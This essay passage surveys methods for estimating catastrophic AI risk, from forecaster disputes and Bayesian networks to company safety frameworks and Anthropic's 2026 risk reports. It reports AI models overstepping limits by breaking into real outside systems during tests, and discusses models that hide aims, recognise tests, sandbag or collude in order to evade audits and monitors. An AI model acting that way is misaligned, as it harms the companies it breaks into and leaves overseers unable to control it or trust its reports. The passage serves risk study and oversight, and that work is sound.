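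Forecasters can earn trust through a track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on ordinary questions does not carry over to rare and unprecedented events, and that a record on rare events takes far too long to build. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 61% if the first forecaster is right and 95% if the second is. If none happened, that would therefore barely favour the second forecaster, even though the two sets of estimates differ tenfold, which is about the gap between the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament.

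They also argue that legitimacy requires a democratic government to give people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that experts' feeling that the risk is 10% is not such a reason.

Grace responds in AI Impacts' FAQ that policy is a bet on the future even if nobody states the odds. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept. When there is no trustworthy model, she prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

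Both sides have a point, and how much the numbers matter depends on what they would be used to decide. A measure is worth its cost if

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk it removes × value of avoiding the catastrophe > cost

Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. If the measure costs $100 billion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above that threshold, so the government need not choose between them. If the measure costs $10 trillion, the threshold rises to 10%, and the measure is worthwhile under the safety leaders' estimate of 25% but not under the other two.

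Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments do not need a precise probability to justify cheap precautions, and they recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs. MIT Sloan describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds, that supports this view. Its 272 participants rated catastrophic AI risks so far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate that even large errors in the ratings would not bring the risks within those levels.

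A long halt to AI development, by contrast, would be expensive, so the choice depends on probabilities that the surveys can't determine. It depends on them even if a government refuses to use them. A government that rejects a halt can at least say whether it believes that the risk is low, that a halt would not work, or that the benefits of AI are worth the danger.

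## Engineering methods adapted to AI: probabilistic risk assessment and Bayesian networks

Safety engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They divide the catastrophe into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and calculate the overall probability from these, whereas survey respondents estimate the overall probability directly. The landmark example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The paper draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build such models for AI.

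An event tree runs in the opposite direction to a fault tree. It starts with a fault, such as a loss of reactor coolant, and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. In an invented example, if a cooling pipe broke once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling failed in one break in 100, and the containment building failed in one in ten of those cases, radiation would escape about once in a million years. Engineers can estimate the frequency of such a rare event without observing it because they can test pumps and valves separately.

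Probabilistic risk assessment assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. That is reasonable for a reactor, whose parts have known functions, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts with measurable failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare applying the method to AI with modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Unlike a valve, a capable AI might also search for ways to achieve a goal and find one that causes an accident its designers didn't list.

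### A survey of hazards and a report card

Wisakanto and colleagues replace the list of faulty parts with a survey of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories. Capabilities are what the AI can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about risky subjects, such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the tools, permissions and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm. Each category branches into more specific hazards. The framework supplies examples, but assessors have to add hazards that fit the system they are assessing.

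Assessors take one aspect of an AI system at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, hold the others fixed and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider competence, where the AI succeeds at something people don't want, and incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. The combination can be worse than either alone, as when an AI that is very good at planning misjudges side effects and carries out an unsafe plan effectively.

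The assessor next traces a pathway from the aspect to the harm. Working forwards, an assessor might go from advanced reasoning to the discovery of a security flaw, then to a power cut and its effects on society. Working backwards, the assessor might start from mass manipulation of the public and identify skill at modelling human psychology as a requirement. The forward search can reveal harms nobody had considered, and the backward search can reveal unexpected ways to cause a familiar harm.

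Assessors then give each scenario a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. Most likelihood levels span a factor of ten, because Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. A fixed table converts the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of it looks like this, with severity measured in deaths (the framework also has scales for financial, environmental and other damage):

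| Chance within the assessment period | 20 or more deaths | 40,000 or more | 500 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 1–10% | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.1–1% | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.01–0.1% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.001–0.01% | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The bands are widest where people disagree most about superintelligence. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction, which would score 9, the same as Irving's 50%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would score 8. The top severity level also starts at 500 million deaths, about 6% of humanity, so a disaster from which people recover can score the same as extinction.

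If members of a team disagree, they compare their reasoning, revise their estimates and keep the highest one, to guard against underestimating the risk. The report card then shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. This prevents many minor hazards from diluting a severe one, but it also hides how risks add up. Ten independent scenarios, each with a 0.9% chance of killing 500 million people, would appear on the card as an 8. The chance that at least one of them happens is 8.6%, which would rate a 9. A careful reader could notice this from a separate matrix, which counts the scenarios at each level.

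When Wisakanto and colleagues published the framework, its workbook was an early spreadsheet version in initial user testing. They accept that two teams using it may reach different results. They chose breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

### Estimating damage one step at a time

The research organisation SaferAI makes the opposite choice and models a few scenarios in detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by combining types of attacker, target and method. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, which they cut to a representative handful, favouring attacks that are plausible and historically common. For each scenario they estimate

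expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles each group's attempts, and raises the chance of breaking into a network from 50% to 60% and of avoiding detection from 50% to 70%, the expected damage rises to about $67 million a year, although no single factor more than doubled.

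The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing several steps, which lets SaferAI connect each step to a benchmark. Experts first estimate the chance of completing a step without AI, using past incidents where they can. They then take a benchmark task and imagine an AI that can solve it reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but can't reliably solve anything harder. They estimate how likely a criminal group with access to that AI would be to complete the step. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve. When a company releases a new model, analysts can find its benchmark score on the curve and read off the estimated risk.

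Each expert gives a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the calculation many times, each time picking one expert at random and drawing a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges. This keeps a consistently pessimistic expert's judgements together, which the 25% average of Bostrom's and Goertzel's views did not do. The runs produce a range of totals, which SaferAI can use to estimate the chance that annual damage will exceed a given sum.

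Murray and colleagues also tested whether a cybersecurity expert would notice false estimates. They falsified three of twelve probabilities and sent all twelve, with supporting reasons, to the expert, who objected to all three false ones. The test involved only one person, but it suggests that experts in this field know enough to recognise a bad estimate. The same test would be hard to run on loss of control, because nobody knows which estimates are bad.

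### Bayesian networks and a worked example

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probability depends on the first. An assessor who learns the state of one node can use the network to update the probabilities of the others. SaferAI's companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), represents each attack scenario as a Bayesian network, so the two approaches share much of their mathematics.

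*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to decide whether an AI system has crossed a limit that calls for action, such as halting development or restricting release. The network would include factors common to many attacks, such as the strength of defences, and estimate the probability that the risk has become intolerable. SaferAI's models instead follow one kind of attack closely and estimate the damage. Companies' existing thresholds mostly rely on a yes-or-no judgement of what a model can do.

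Such a network can combine expert opinion with data by treating an opinion as a number of imaginary observations. If an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 10% and the assessor gives this estimate the weight of 20 observations, the estimate counts as two successes in 20 attempts. If 80 real tests then produce 24 successes, the combined estimate is 26 in 100, or 26%. The original opinion matters less as more data arrive.

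A small network for loss of control shows how a test result changes an estimate. All its numbers are invented. A company is deciding whether to give a new model more independence, and the network has four nodes:

- The model has hidden aims that conflict with human oversight (20% likely).
- The model can recognise when people are testing it (50% likely, whether or not it has hidden aims).
- A safety audit flags a problem.
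- People lose control of the model.

The first two nodes affect the last two as follows:

| The model | Chance that the audit flags a problem | Chance of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Has hidden aims and recognises tests | 10% | 20% |
| Has hidden aims but doesn't recognise tests | 80% | 5% |
| Has no hidden aims | 5% | 0% |

Before the audit, the chance of loss of control is 20% × (50% × 20% + 50% × 5%), or 2.5%. Suppose the audit then finds nothing. In 1,000 such cases, the audit would find nothing in 870. The model would have hidden aims and recognise tests in 90 of those, have hidden aims but not recognise tests in 20, and have no hidden aims in 760. The chance of loss of control is now

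(90 × 20% + 20 × 5%) ÷ 870 = 2.2%

The clean audit barely lowers the estimated risk, because most models with hidden aims that pass it can recognise tests, and those models are also the most dangerous. If a second experiment shows that this model recognises tests, the estimate rises to 3.8%, and a company that had promised to pause at 3% would have to pause. If the audit had flagged a problem and nobody had run the second experiment, the estimate would have been 4.6%.

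All these results except the 3.8% depend on the 50%, which is only a guess about whether the AI can recognise tests. Murray and colleagues expect a similar weakness in real risk models. If an AI deliberately underperforms, or its testers don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities, every estimate based on the tests will be too low. They think the probability of this would matter more than any other number in the risk model.

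Bayesian networks also have technical limits. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten other yes-or-no nodes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their values. A standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show a company tightening its security after a warning and an AI then adapting to the new security.

### What the workshop left unsolved

The workshop paper reviews methods that several of its authors developed, which makes its long list of unsolved problems more convincing. The hardest problem is validating the models. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but a model of AI catastrophe is meant to prevent the events that would show whether it was right.

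Jackson and colleagues suggest two partial checks. Analysts can vary an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes. They can also test one step of a scenario, for example by measuring how much a model helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the experts' prediction. SaferAI hopes to register such predictions in advance. One of its models already predicts that ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks once AI has mastered a benchmark called BountyBench, an increase large enough for security firms to see. But AI and criminal tactics are both changing fast, so it would be difficult to prove that AI caused the increase.

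Because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether a risk score predicts failures in contained simulations. In these, an AI might expand its abilities beyond what it is authorised to have, undermine other AIs, hide a second objective behind obedient answers, or cooperate with other AIs to get around restrictions. A score that predicts these failures would be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. It would not show how often simulated failures lead to real ones, and an AI that recognised the simulation might behave differently outside it.

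Suitable experts are also hard to find. Few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons well, and estimating a single SaferAI scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. Workshop participants considered using superforecasters as a partial replacement, but doubted whether their skill extends to such technical questions. SaferAI has also had language models stand in for the experts, and the models' estimates followed a similar trend to those of one of two human groups. Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI to judge the danger of AI is circular. The problem would be more serious if models could tell what the estimates were for and had a reason to influence them.

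Risk models need to be kept up to date, because an outdated model can be worse than none. Each scenario depends on particular defences, criminal habits and AI abilities, any of which can change within months. Workshop participants favoured recording every assumption and revising the model when one fails, for instance after a much more capable AI is released, as well as on fixed dates. They doubted that the field has the money or staff to keep up.

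Adding quantities to a model doesn't necessarily improve it, because it also adds pairs that might be correlated. Five quantities have ten such pairs, and ten have 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The workshop therefore preferred several simpler models to a single elaborate one. If one safeguard reduces risk more than another in models with different assumptions, a government can act on that ranking even when the models' estimates of total risk differ widely.

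### What the EU Code asks for

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to modelling the systemic risks of their most advanced models. The code lists four such risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" modelling methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify.

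*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the Code defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. This definition does not require numbers, so a careful flowchart could count as the model, although the Code also calls for an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds that researchers often develop scenarios and numbers separately. A company could therefore produce a detailed scenario and an unrelated probability estimate, and neither could be used to check the other.

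*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* offers a way to match methods to risks. It describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions: whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from an AI's competence or its failure, whether humans or AIs cause it, how many agents take part, whether the causal path is linear, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is a direct effect or a later consequence. It then maps each risk's pathway from hazard to harm. Traditional engineering methods suit a biological weapons attack, for example, because the attack is intentional, its causal path is linear, and a human causes the harm using a capable AI.

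For non-linear risks, where small failures interact, the paper recommends techniques such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA treats a system as a set of controllers and the things they control. Analysts ask which commands would be unsafe, and how a controller might give one even when no part has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies it to AI, using the example of an intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chat messages. One factor is the controller's understanding of the system. Overseers who wrongly believed that an AI was reporting everything it found might give it more freedom, and each of their decisions would look reasonable at the time. STPA can expose that weakness without estimating its probability, but this also means it can't show whether the overall risk is 0.1% or 10%.

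### From cyberattacks to superintelligence

SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues believe it also applies to loss of control, because both involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. A sudden takeover fits that description, and Carlsmith's premises or RAND's requirements could provide the steps. Gradual disempowerment fits much less well. SaferAI does not claim that its method works for diffuse risks that develop through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

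Even for a sudden takeover, most of the inputs that the cyber method needs are missing. It starts from the risk without AI, and loss of control has no such baseline. The method also favours scenarios that have happened before, but no AI has ever taken over. Cybersecurity has a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, built from real incidents, and Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control. The benchmark curve would also have to extend to tasks that no human can do, so experts would have to guess what an AI could achieve after solving a problem they don't understand.

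Omitted pathways also matter more for superintelligence. SaferAI's cyber models cover roughly the next year, and Murray and colleagues argue that entirely new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk in that time. With a superintelligence, one unlisted pathway could account for most of the risk. The workshop paper warns that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. Existential catastrophe is an extreme event, and Murray and colleagues add that their simulations probably underestimate the total where rare events cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling such extremes separately.

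The methods are more useful for the narrower question of whether a particular model could cause a loss of control in the next year or so. Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to assign a low likelihood if evidence shows that a system lacks an ability the pathway requires. Repeating that analysis for each new model would show when this reasoning no longer applied. But by then the model might be good enough at hiding its abilities to make the evidence unreliable, as in the invented audit. Irving's "phase shift", the point at which AI surpasses its supervisors, would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

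Murray and colleagues note that American aviation regulators require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A manufacturer that cannot show that its design meets this limit has not met the standard, even if its aircraft has never crashed. If a regulator treated superintelligence the same way, the developer would have to show that the probability of catastrophe was low enough, which no developer could do with today's methods. The regulator would not need to know the probability itself.

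## AI companies' assessments of their own models

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI list abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, check whether their models have them, and argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. No AI company can yet meet a standard like the one aviation regulators set for aircraft. The three companies describe the risk in words such as "low" rather than as probabilities, and the company that built the model usually makes the final judgement.

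### Thresholds for automated AI research

The safety frameworks in force in late 2026 are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI still described its framework as the foundation of its approach. All three set thresholds for AI that automates AI research.

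| Company | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests, outside review |
| Google DeepMind (acceleration) | AI has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Strong security; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
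| Google DeepMind (automation) | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with exceptional security |
| OpenAI (High) | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |

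Anthropic defines a doubled pace as making two years' progress in one. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold a year. The pace must be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI only keeps progress from slowing down. If researchers working alone would now manage half the old pace and AI made up the other half, the threshold would not be met, even though half of the progress came from AI that might be sabotaging the work.

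GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Under the current version, crossing the threshold requires a delay in only two situations. One is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither applies in a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

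Google DeepMind considers evidence from early-warning tests and from its own data on how much AI speeds up its research. Once a model crosses either threshold, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It can continue development without one.

The framework also has an earlier warning level for loss of control. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then reassesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if needed. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique, welcomes such early levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

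OpenAI's Critical threshold has the firmest response on paper, but it could take effect late. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't define "several months" or explain how to compare one generation of models with another. At five times the normal pace, three months would bring 15 months of progress and seven months would bring almost three years. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's safety documentation that no external evaluator had examined. After testing a newer model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in another category, cybersecurity.

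### From claims to a rating of "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the models the company had in use on 15 July. They include Model 2, an unreleased system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's best public model at the time. The longest argument in the 186-page report is about misalignment. It covers eight ways a model could deliberately make a later catastrophe more likely, such as undermining safety research, corrupting the training of its successors, or escaping and running on its own.

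Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and adds up the risk from each:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
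| Unknown, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

The evidence for the second row includes the record of earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately used flawed training, a review of how it trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the support for the third row is mostly past experience. The safeguards are mostly monitoring, based on the argument that a model planning a catastrophe would have to think about it so much that monitors would catch it at least once.

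Anthropic also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and acknowledges that many of its other claims depend on this one. In tests, the models were bad at complex reasoning without writing it down, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only when they could get away with it.

A hypothetical example shows how much the risk can depend on a model's ability to hide its aims. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has hidden aims that would lead to catastrophe unless it is stopped. Safeguards stop such a model 95% of the time if it is bad at hiding its aims, but only 20% of the time if it is good at it. If there is a 5% chance that the model is good at hiding them, the risk of catastrophe is 0.175%. For a successor with a 50% chance of being good at it, the risk is 0.85%, almost five times as high, even though the successor is no more likely to be misaligned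 and the safeguards are the same.

Anthropic's claims together implied a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. This was the second increase in its rating in six months. In February it had rated the risk "very low". In April its rating for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

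Mowshowitz accepts the final rating but not all of the reasoning. He argues that if misalignment affected a model in many situations and Anthropic still hadn't found it, Anthropic's safeguards would probably miss it too. He also objects that the eight pathways cover only intentional harm, when an AI could do serious damage as a side effect of pursuing something else. Ruling out these pathways is also weak evidence about unlisted ones, the same difficulty RAND faced with unknown weapons.

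Outsiders had limited means of checking these assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

### A threshold met in advance

The August report also rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but less confidently than before. One reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of the report, is that the models had become too capable for the company's best task-based tests to measure. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude,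 Anthropic's family of models, was also writing a "large majority" of the code the company adopted. Anthropic still thought AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two.

METR saw the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, and no available measurement could reliably distinguish that from 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR later estimated that the speed-up for October was also about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

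Doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger boost to research. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and this computing power matter equally, and the computing power grows no faster than before, making algorithms improve s times as fast takes s<sup>2</sup> times as much effective labour, or four to nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally estimate 12 times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study or see the redacted evidence, and she calls her figure very uncertain.

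Anthropic then changed its position within weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's stock-market filings. In early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in its documentation for a new model, Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

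The two statements are compatible, and acting on a forecast makes sense because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast, since Anthropic redacted its predictions for future models from METR's report. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but a finding about future models might not trigger that requirement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the policy, can still request a review. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications of the finding.

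### What the assessments missed

Incidents during security tests in 2026 provided unplanned evidence about these arguments. Failures at OpenAI led to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems, and later disclosed a fourth. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

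In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta confirmed a similar failure, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and Google confirmed others, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

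Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, or 21 per million. The delay in finding the incidents is more worrying than the rate, because Anthropic's August argument relied on monitors to catch a dangerous model. These models weren't hiding their behavior, so they should have been among the easier ones to catch.

Another safeguard had failed unnoticed for longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic disclosed in the August report. The disclosure supports publishing such reports, but it is also a reason to discount claims about safeguards that nobody has recently checked.

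Models also recognise some tests. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its alignment tests, but its report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* points out that companies will need new ways to study models that no longer fall for contrived tests. The break-ins show the opposite problem, in which a model mistakes the real world for a test. Teaching models to treat every situation as real might prevent some accidents, but it wouldn't stop a deceptive model from working out when people were watching.

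### From one model to the next

The August report covers misalignment risk only from models that existed in July. It includes harm those models might do by corrupting their successors, but not the risk from successors that are more capable or become misaligned for other reasons. Anthropic's rating of "low" is compatible with Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years, since most of that risk could come from future models.

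The companies have a reasonable case for assessing one model at a time. They can test an existing model, watch how people use it and fit safeguards to its weaknesses, but they can't do this for a model that doesn't exist. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a future model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards that model will need. Google DeepMind may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

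This works as long as the risk rises in small steps and each assessment is about as reliable as the last, but neither is assured. Anthropic's report lists the possibility of a sudden change in abilities or behaviour with scale as a limitation. The company's policy allows up to six months between risk reports. If progress doubled in speed, that gap would cover what used to be a year's progress. Anthropic does promise a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

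The evidence also gets weaker as models improve. In February Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold for automated research was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In April it argued that Mythos Preview would probably behave because earlier models had not consistently defied their instructions, but admitted that its standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models", as Transformer reported. The safe record of weaker models is poor evidence of how a model that can do things they couldn't will behave. A series of reports could correctly rate the risk as low until one got it wrong, probably the report on the most capable model.

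A risk report would be useful for the next model only if it stated which results would invalidate its argument. In Anthropic's case, an obvious candidate is a finding that a model can carry out complex plans without any sign of them in its written reasoning. A company could commit to stop training more capable models if it found this, whatever its competitors were doing.

### Doubts inside the companies and checks from outside

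Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. The companies had struggled to contain or control these models in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

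In its reply, Anthropic identifies a gap in any system that focuses on public release. A model that is never released can still write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Google DeepMind's framework covers high-risk internal use for this reason.

In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They did not ask for a pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the people who run these companies say that competition limits what they can do alone.

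Amodei still considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and audits, require companies to host evaluators with employee-like access, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

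Outside scrutiny was patchy until February and March 2026, when METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR described the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The group's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have depended on terms that Anthropic agreed to.

The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, extends outside checks to more companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. An auditor with good access could find a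 filter that isn't running or a test environment connected to the internet. Judging whether the next model will be safe would also require access to the company's forecasts, which Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment.
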